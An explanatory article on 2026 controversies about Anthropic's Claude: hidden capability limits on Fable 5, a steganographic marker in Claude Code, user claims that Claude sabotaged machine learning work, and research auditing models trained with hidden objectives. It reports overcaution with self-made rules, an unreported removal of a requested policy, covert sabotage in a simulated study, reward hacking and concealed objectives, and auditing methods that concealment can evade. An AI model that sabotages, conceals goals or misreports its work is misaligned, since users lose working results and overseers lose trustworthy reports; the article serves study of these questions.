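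With undercover mode, the maintainers of public projects could therefore receive a contribution from an Anthropic employee without learning that Claude had written it. The mode hid nothing from Claude Code's customers about their own work. The security company Trend Micro describes it as a way to stop staff from accidentally revealing internal information. Another Hacker News commenter objected that the instructions go further than this, and they do, since a programmer can admit to using an AI without revealing a code name. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment, and the source code does not show how many contributions employees made in this way.

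The leak also exposed a flag called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published five weeks before the leak, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

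According to Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the source on 31 March, Claude Code sends a request to Anthropic's server to add definitions of fake tools to the system prompt when the flag is on. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would also record the fake tools, which would spoil their training data.

The request goes out only if Anthropic included the feature in that build, the user is running the command-line version, the program is connected directly to Anthropic, and a setting that Anthropic controls remotely is on. The leaked code could not show whether that setting was on, so it proves that Anthropic built the decoys but not that any customer's session ever contained them.

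Kim also found a pattern that checked users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks". Kim told Scientific American that the pattern measured whether users were getting more frustrated from one release to the next and did not affect Claude's answers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was more concerned about what a company might later do with such a record.

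Another function could attach a computed code to each request so that Anthropic's server could confirm the request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. Hardware attestation would do the reverse, letting customers check a model host.

### The limits in the Fable 5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its system card stated that the model would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original wording, which stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic estimated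 that the safeguards would affect "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

The card listed three methods as examples but did not specify which Anthropic used. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. If a user asked how to train a model across 10,000 chips, the software could add an instruction to keep the answer general, and the user would see only the original question.

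A steering vector changes the model's internal activity instead. While a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, h. Engineers can find a list v that corresponds to some trait, such as vagueness, and add it with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The prompt and the weights stay the same, but the model now computes its answer from an altered state.

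Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the last method, is a light form of retraining. Engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. In a common version, they take a table of weights W and add the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, the add-on contains 200,000, or 0.2% as many. A company can apply the add-on to one request and not the next. Applying it without telling the user would be model substitution, because an altered version would answer under the name Fable 5.

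An auditor could have inspected Fable 5's stored weights and found nothing wrong, because all of these changes can take effect only while the model is running. In the later version of the card, Anthropic confirmed that the safeguards had involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the safeguards it launched, but it did not say in that passage how much worse the answers became.

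Anthropic's stated reason was that it did not want to speed up AI development, especially by helping developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them. After the announcement caused an outcry, a spokesperson added a national security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

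Several news reports misdescribed the safeguard. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) treated it as a measure against distillation, but Fable 5 had a separate safeguard for that, which was visible from the start. Distillation is also a different activity from asking how models are trained, since a rival can copy Claude's answers about cookery, and a student can ask about training pipelines without copying anything.

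Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also described a switch of models. Anthropic had written the opposite in the card. The controversy began because people read the card, not because they noticed the model's behaviour, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes for One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* more accurately described the guardrail as invisible and the card as upfront about it. However, a user who had read all 319 pages of the card still would not have known which answers to distrust.

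### The chance of meeting a rare safeguard

Suppose that a tester who had not read the card sent Fable 5 a random sample of ordinary requests. The formula for the bank's paired applications, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that n requests all miss the safeguard, where p is now 0.03%. For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − 0.0003)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9997 ≈ 9,985

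The tester would need about 10,000 requests. Someone who sent 20 a day would take 16 months.

Testers can find the safeguard with far fewer requests if they choose the subject. If half of all requests about pretraining pipelines trigger it, five requests give a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. If only one in ten does, 29 requests give a 95% chance.

The share of requests affected could also be far higher than the 0.03% average at the most affected organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent the average number of requests, the safeguard would act on 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower the share. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%, and about 100 of their ordinary requests would probably include an affected one.

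But users could encounter the safeguard without noticing it, because a weakened answer carried no label and a model can give a mediocre answer for many reasons. By the sample-size formula used earlier for model hosts, a tester needs about 290 questions for each version to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%. The tester also needs an unrestricted version for comparison. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, but Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Comparing Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.8 might have raised suspicion if Fable's usual lead disappeared on questions about training, but it could not have ruled out that Fable was just weaker on those questions.

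Outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% because there were no notices to count. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on Twitter were confident the real rate was much higher.

### The objections and the reversal

The backlash began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects objections from several well-known figures in AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case for seeing AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its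 rivals. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when researchers used it to develop AI for diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly released models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they were irritating. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not built a visible filter for AI research as well, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned", and suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

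On 10 June Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation the company posted on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time. Customers who connected their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

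This met Lambert's demand, although Lambert wrote that it did not fully restore trust. It did not address Howard's or Neyshabur's complaints, which apply equally to a visible limit. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such requests altogether.

Anthropic also rewrote the card on 11 June. It noted the change in a list of corrections at the front, but replaced the original description and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the earlier safeguards. The card now describes a safeguard that notifies the user, and readers have to go to copies such as Willison's or Lambert's for the wording that caused the dispute.

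The episode also made Claude's genuine mistakes harder to recognise. In the same card, Anthropic considered the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this concern was in tension with a safeguard that deliberately made Claude worse at such research. A developer who got a bad answer about a training pipeline on 9 June could not tell whether the cause was Anthropic's safeguard, sabotage by the model, or an ordinary mistake. Claude was again accused of sabotaging users' work in November 2026.

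### Benchmarks that mixed two models

After the change, Fable 5 handled requests about AI development with the system it already used for hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's revised card, the form of the notice depends on the product. The web, desktop and phone apps automatically switch to the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and notify the user. Software that connects directly to Anthropic receives a refusal unless the customer has opted into automatic fallback. Some other products record the switch as a separate event.

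This complicated independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model had answered. Testers who received refusals had to decide whether to count them as failures or let Opus 4.8 try the question. The choice could make an enormous difference:

| Test | Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 filling in | Fable 5 alone |
|---|---|---|
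| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56%, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks that Fable 5 completed without a switch |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The gap between the two scores means that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards misclassified science questions as dangerous and intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. The tasks without a switch are a different and possibly easier set, so the two figures in that row are not directly comparable.

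Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw a fallback on about 8% of tasks and published only the blended score. It ranked Fable 5 first. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its secret questions.

Anthropic's own results show the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source, Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5 because the model's hacking classifier blocks that kind of task.

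Most of these interventions concerned science or hacking, where Fable 5's interventions had been visible from the start, so the reversal of 11 June can explain only a small part of the trouble. Testers could separate the two models only because of the notices. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long engineering problems that includes designing new methods for training models. If the hidden safeguard had acted when an outsider ran one of these, the tester would have published a poor score with no sign of the cause.

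### Whether visible safeguards are easier to evade

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can also target fewer requests. Mowshowitz explained that a notice gives everyone an "oracle" that reveals whether a request has triggered the classifier, so the company has to compensate by blocking a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones.

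Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade. Suppose someone thinks of 20 ways to disguise a request for help with a forbidden training pipeline. If the safeguard is visible, they learn within minutes which disguises work. If it is hidden and lowers Claude's success rate from 80% to 70%, they need about 290 test tasks to check each disguise, or 5,800 in all.

However, the more the safeguard lowers the success rate, the easier it is to detect. If it lowered the rate from 80% to 30%, the same formula gives about 12 tasks per disguise, which an engineer at an AI company could easily run. A safeguard strong enough to hold back a rival would therefore be fairly easy for that rival to detect. The rival's engineers would also be better able to run the tests than a student who had triggered the safeguard by accident.

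Anthropic's other safeguards further weaken the case for hiding safeguards. Anthropic made those for hacking and biology visible from the beginning, although helping someone make a weapon seems at least as serious as helping a competitor. The visible safeguards have not been easy to defeat. Mowshowitz reports that about 2,000 private attempts on Fable 5 failed to produce a universal way around its safeguards. But Britain's AI Security Institute got the underlying model to answer a single hacking request after a few hours, and to carry out longer hacking work after two days.

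Mowshowitz concluded that hiding the safeguard was worse than letting people evade it. If, for illustration, a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about 3% of them, the worry does more damage than openly downgrading 0.3% would. The outcry showed that such worry was widespread among AI researchers.

Mowshowitz also defended Anthropic against its harsher critics by pointing out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, often without users knowing. But developers frequently do not understand what their training has suppressed, so they could not warn users about it. With Fable 5, however, Anthropic's software identified each request whose response it was going to weaken, and could have notified the user then. The need for robustness was a good reason to delay the model's release or block more requests, and Anthropic eventually did block more.

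### The marker in Claude Code's date line

On 30 June 2026, a web developer known as Thereallo published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, an analysis of Claude Code version 2.1.196. Claude Code includes the date in the system prompt, in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The analysis showed that the program could alter the punctuation of this line to carry a hidden message, a technique called steganography.

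The program did this only if the user had set it to send requests somewhere other than Anthropic's official address. People do so to use a company's internal gateway, a service that routes requests between models, or a reseller. The program compared the address with two concealed lists and chose one of four apostrophes that look almost identical on most screens:

| Address of the gateway | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
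|---|---|
| On neither list | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark |
| Contains a listed AI developer's name | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Both | Modifier letter prime |

If the computer's clock was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, the program also changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The four apostrophes and two date formats made eight combinations, enough to encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions about the user. A developer in Shanghai whose gateway address ended in ".cn" and contained "deepseek" would have sent the date with slashes and a modifier letter prime.

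The lists included Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, Chinese AI developers, and many services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic had scrambled the lists so that a search of the program for "deepseek" would find nothing. Thereallo's evidence is strong. The program carried Anthropic's digital signature, and Thereallo published the relevant code and a hash of the file, so other people could check the finding in their own copies.

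*Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) is only roughly right in describing the code as tracking users in China. The code marked the date sent by someone in Ohio who used a listed reseller, but not the date sent by someone in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic. Anthropic would also receive the marker only if the gateway passed the request on to Claude.

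Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, confirmed on X that the company had introduced the marker in March as an "experiment" to combat unauthorised resellers and distillation. The contents of the lists fit this explanation. Shihipar said Anthropic had since developed stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* reports that he expected the removal to reach users in a release on 1 July. By Shihipar's dates, the marker was already about three months old when the US government decided on 12 June to restrict foreigners' access, a decision that Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests might have prompted it.

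Kim's analysis of the source code leaked at the end of March did not mention the marker. Either that version did not yet contain it, or Kim missed it among the half a million lines.

Thereallo did not consider the marker malicious, but argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled and documented field. A reseller could have deleted such a field, which is presumably why Anthropic hid the information in a sentence. But the hidden version was also easy to defeat by changing the gateway's name or the computer's time zone. Thereallo thought the marker would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups, because a serious adversary would make these changes.

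In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude. On 3 July Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks" in a memo. The published code does not support that description if a back door means a way for outsiders to get into a computer. It only added information to requests that the user was already sending. The code on users' computers does not show what Anthropic's servers did with a marked request. Shihipar's explanation, as Belanger reported it, did not cover this either, and according to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account by 7 July.

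## The November 2026 claims that Claude sabotages users' work

In late November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberately damaging their machine learning projects while appearing to help. Anthropic denied this. The accusation was much harder to check than the claim that Claude Code carried a hidden marker, which users could look for in their own copy of the program. Any tendency to sabotage would most likely be in the model's trained weights, so no file that users could inspect would prove Anthropic's denial.

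### The allegations

Pietro Schirano, an AI developer and former Anthropic contractor, started the dispute on 24 November by writing on X that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Pearl (2026) explains in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that he meant machine learning research. Schirano said he had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage, which sends such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead. He also wrote that Claude would admit to a mistake without explaining it. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026).

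About two days later, a developer known as Astropulse, who works on AI pixel art, published a comparison of output from two image models. One was trained for 24,000 steps (updates of the model's weights) with Claude's help, and the other for only 4,000 steps with Gemini Neon's. The Gemini version looked better. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit other projects and concluded that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes reportedly made one of the tools run 1.6 times faster.

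*刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists the faults that Astropulse reported in the training code. Astropulse said Claude had frozen the part of the model that handles text descriptions, despite being told not to. It said Claude had also ignored a request to store the numerical form of each description, so the program recalculated it at every step. Astropulse also reported that the program repeated a procedure called gradient accumulation four to six times per step, which slowed the training.

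Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating platform Keeper, complained about Claude's work on a product rather than on research. Keeper was building filters for race and IQ. Kozloski wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He published a timestamped record. He said Claude agreed to add a policy on race, later removed it, and did not report the removal.

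### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, answered Schirano the next day. He wrote that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is responding to users. In a longer reply on 27 November, he wrote, "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He acknowledged that Anthropic had hidden some limits on Fable 5 for two days in June, and said that people were now sharing screenshots of that model's outdated system card.

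Arbus suspected that some of the reports described what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. For example, an agent might decide early in a job not to use data about race, and keep following that rule after the user has told it otherwise. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Arbus said that overcaution was not specific to machine learning. He advised users to have Claude list its own rules and delete the unwanted ones, and asked anyone affected to send Anthropic the session ID.

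Even if the statement about training is true, it does not show that Claude never sabotages work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a simulated AI research project in 11 of 20 runs, although no Claude model did so in that test.

### The announced limit on Fable 5.2

Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Anthropic had announced this two weeks before Schirano's post, in its release post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wrote that it had limited advances in the skills that could most directly speed up AI development, including improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out individual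 calculations on an AI chip. In those areas the two new models perform "at about the level of Opus 5.5", a cheaper Claude model.

According to the same passage, the change did not affect programming by agents, hardware development or traditional machine learning research, and Anthropic does not alter these abilities while serving the model. Requests about a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, go to Claude Opus 5, and the user can see the switch. Arbus's description therefore matches what Anthropic had published before anyone accused it of sabotage.

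This limit works differently from the one in June. Anthropic set it during training, so no software decides to weaken a particular answer, and a notice has no point at which to appear. The user gets the model's best attempt, which is worse than it might have been. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, did not accept Arbus's defence. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports his view that a company commits sabotage if it silently makes a model worse at tasks that compete with its own business. That is a fair objection to an unannounced limit. Anthropic had announced this one in its release post, though users who skipped the post would not know about it.

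The limit could explain some disappointing work on kernels or language models. Breunig points to a benchmark for AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than a rival model, GLM-5.3. But Astropulse was training an image model and Kozloski was building a dating product, so neither complaint falls clearly within the areas Anthropic named. The training could have had wider effects than Anthropic intended. KIberblick argues that Anthropic cannot rule out that users will notice the limit in work they consider ordinary machine learning.

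Users can at least identify the visible blocks. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, which KIberblick checked, these refusals carry the label "frontier_llm", and harmless machine learning work can trigger them. If a session contains neither that label nor a notice of a switch, the user has to look for another cause.

### Why Claude's apologies prove little

Many users offered Claude's own admissions as evidence. How much an apology proves depends on how much more likely Claude is to apologise after sabotage than after an honest mistake or good work:

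odds of sabotage after an apology = odds before × P(apology if sabotage) ÷ P(apology if no sabotage)

Suppose a user initially puts the chance that Claude sabotaged their work at 10%. If Claude apologises to an angry user 98% of the time when it has sabotaged the work and 95% of the time when it hasn't, an apology should raise that estimate only to 10.3%.

Those percentages are invented, but Breunig argues that the real ones are probably close together. After a long, disappointing session, a model will almost always apologise, even for a good choice. Breunig attributes this to the training that makes models follow instructions, and suggests testing it by pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work. A user who demands to know why Claude sabotaged a project has already shown which answer they want. For the same reason, a denial from Claude would not show that it hadn't sabotaged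 the project.

Experiments also give reasons to doubt models' accounts of themselves when nobody is pressuring them. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but researchers still treat written reasoning with caution. When Lynch and colleagues investigated why newer models misbehaved, they cited the 2025 study and also tested how altering the scenario changed the behaviour.

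The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in lines that Breunig quotes, also reports that researchers asked Mythos 5.2 about the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The model endorsed the document, but added in every response that nobody should trust this endorsement because it had been trained on the document. Some of its answers about its own welfare repeated text from the internet almost word for word. A model's fluent account of its motives may therefore be adapted from its training text.

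Asking a model why it did something can still be useful. Breunig notes that the answer will often mention an instruction or remark from hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look up. The evidence is then the earlier text and what Claude did with it, both of which anyone with the full record can examine.

### What the audit and the records show

Gemini Neon's audit of Astropulse's projects had no control group. Nobody gave Gemini similar code by other models and human programmers, with the authors' names removed, and asked the same questions. If Gemini found deliberate slowdowns in 60% of Claude's projects, that would mean very little if it also found them in 55% of everyone else's, but it would deserve a proper investigation if the figure for everyone else were 5%. A model told to look for sabotage is also likely to interpret ordinary bad code as sabotage, for the same reason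 that Claude is likely to apologise.

The 1.6-fold increase in speed is better evidence because timing the code can confirm it without relying on Gemini's judgment. It shows that the code was slower than it had to be, but not why, and programmers often find similar speedups in code written in good faith.

The comparison of 24,000 steps with 4,000 is less decisive than it looks, because it involves only one training run on each side, and the runs could differ in their code and settings as well as in the assistant used. The number of steps is also a poor measure of the amount of training, since a step can process a few images or hundreds. If the part of Claude's version that handles text was frozen, extra steps might not have helped much. Gradient accumulation is a standard technique that saves memory by adding up the results of several small batches before updating the weights. Ignoring two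 explicit instructions is a real failure, but a model could make these mistakes through carelessness rather than hostility.

Kozloski's record is the best evidence of hidden behaviour, if his description is accurate, because it shows a sequence of events and does not depend on Claude's explanation or a rival's opinion. It also fits Anthropic's account, although overcaution would explain only why Claude removed the policy on race, not why it failed to report the removal. Either way, the product did not do what the customer had asked, and he had to discover this himself.

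Breunig describes a more ordinary version of the problem. During some experiments, an offhand remark would lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without saying so. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble. Breunig mostly solved the problem by instructing Claude to change only one thing at a time. Breunig's explanation is that companies now build models to make decisions without constantly checking with the user, and a decision that the user dislikes and didn't know about can look like sabotage. This is also one person's experience, but Breunig had seen only screenshots and second-hand reports from the accusers, not complete records or repeatable experiments.

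### Xinya Du's experiment

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, published the first controlled test within days. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) gave Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, the same task in every session and changed only what it was told about how its work would be used. In one group of sessions, Claude Code received only the task. In the second, it was also told that the code would become training data for a new model. In the third, it was told this and that no human would review the output.

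The main task came from KernelBench, a set of problems in which the model rewrites part of a neural network to run faster on a graphics chip. A session succeeded only if the rewritten code, called a kernel, compiled, gave correct results on new inputs, and ran faster than the version in PyTorch, a standard software library. In the initial run, on eight network designs, the success rate was 0.92 for the plain task and 0.69 when Claude expected no review. This relative drop of 25% seemed to support the claims of sabotage.

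Others then pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. Sessions with the full description took longer, and 39% of them reached the limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. A slower session can fail because it runs out of time, even if its work is just as good. But the limit may not explain the whole gap. KIberblick reports that seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed.

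Du repeated the experiment on 36 other designs, and the gap shrank to 7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 25% worse to 11% better, so the difference was not statistically significant. Sessions told only about the training data did worse than those also told about the lack of review, which is hard to reconcile with a model that misbehaves when nobody is watching. But the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a real drop, even one as large as in the initial run.

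By 4 December Du had extended the study to 855 sessions, according to Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*. The new version allowed 60 minutes and added a description in which a staff engineer checks every line and signs off by name. The results, with those of a second task, were:

| Test | Success | Effort when Claude expected no review |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels, 8 designs, 20-minute limit | 0.92 for the plain task, 0.69 with no review | Sessions took 42% longer |
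| Kernels, 36 designs | Gap of 7%, not significant | |
| Kernels, 60-minute limit | About nine in ten under every description | 25% longer, with 22% more turns |
| Repairing a bug planted in a small language model's training script | All 162 sessions | 19% more turns and the same time, in the first 81 sessions |

The extra effort was the more consistent result. Du suggests that Claude may spend more time checking its work when it expects no review, but leaves the cause open. Holding back would normally mean doing less, so the extra work does not fit the accusation that Claude holds back well, although it takes more of the user's time and costs more money.

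Every version of the tasks involved machine learning, including the plain one, so comparing the descriptions would show no difference if Claude sabotaged all such work equally. The success rates are better evidence of whether it did. A model that sabotaged machine learning "at every stage" would be unlikely to write a correct and faster kernel nine times in ten, or to repair the training script every time. But the script was easy to repair, so this task could not reveal a small loss of quality. KIberblick also notes that the late-November version of the study did not include Fable 5.2, the model with the announced limit, or any model from another company.

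### A test that could settle the accusation

A fair test would use pairs of tasks that need the same code but have different stated purposes. For example, training language models and simulating the weather both involve multiplying large tables of numbers, so testers could request the same calculation once for a new language model and once for a weather forecast. If Claude consistently wrote better code for the forecast, a lack of skill could not explain the difference.

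The testers would give both versions to Claude and to a rival model, with the same tools and a generous time limit, starting a new session each time. File names and comments would have to be neutral. Du's initial run did not meet this condition, because the script that checked the kernels contained comments about the study's purpose. A program would score the results, and reviewers would then look for subtler faults without knowing which model had written the code or what that model had been told. The testers would also give the reviewers some code with deliberate faults, to measure how many they caught, and some written by careful engineers, to measure false alarms.

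The result of interest is a difference between two differences:

effect = (Claude on AI − Claude on weather) − (rival on AI − rival on weather)

If Claude succeeds on 70% of the AI versions and 80% of the weather versions, while the rival succeeds on 80% of both, the effect is −10 percentage points. The rival's results show whether the AI description makes the task harder for any model. The sample-size formula used earlier for model hosts needs one change, which is to add up p(1 − p) for all four groups:

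n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 540

The testers would need about 540 sessions in each group, or 2,160 in all, which is two and a half times the size of Du's extended study. They should test both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and keep work on kernels and language model architecture separate from ordinary machine learning. A drop only in kernel and architecture work would agree with Anthropic's announcement, while a drop in ordinary machine learning would contradict it.

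Du's extended study appears to be the only controlled test published by early December. It used fresh inputs and objective scores but did not compare models or use tasks unrelated to AI.

Even the larger test could only put an upper limit on how often sabotage happens on the kinds of task it includes, so it could not rule out hidden behaviour. After n sessions without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n. All 162 repairs in Du's study succeeded, so Claude could still fail at that task up to about 1.8% of the time. If sabotage affected 0.03% of sessions, the rate Anthropic estimated for its June safeguard, 162 sessions would have a 95% chance of missing it entirely. A model that recognised the test could also behave well until it was over.

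## Experiments with deliberately hidden objectives

Nobody knows for certain whether Claude has a hidden tendency to sabotage machine learning work, so nobody can check whether a test that finds no sabotage is correct. Researchers get round this problem by planting a hidden objective in a model and counting how often auditors who have not been told the objective find it.

### The four-team audit of 2025

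Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks, and reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model.

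*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not. Training data can help because it may still contain the examples that taught the model its objective. But only one team was restricted to the API, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

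Asking the model directly about its objective had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, according to a summary of the result in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. These programs break a model's internal activity down into simpler features, which researchers can often match to a topic or an idea.

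Marks and colleagues also introduced an indirect way to question a model, in which the auditor has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when responding as the assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer, so later experiments mostly use AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that its agent won 42% of the time on a challenge previously given to human teams. Techzine links that figure to a set-up in which several agents worked together.

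### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench extends the experiment from one model to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had supposedly appeared.

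Many of these models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore rewrote these answers to remove the revealing parts and trained the models on the results. Half of the models were also given the original answers as examples of what not to say, and these models concealed the behaviour better. Combining the two ways of teaching a behaviour with the two ways of teaching concealment gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

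The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
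| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

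The helper model wrote varied prompts for the technique, ran them all and returned the results. The three most successful tools are black-box, since they use only inputs and outputs, but they need control over the raw text that reaches the model, which chat apps don't normally offer. The agent with "nothing" was closer to an ordinary user, although it too could write the system prompt.

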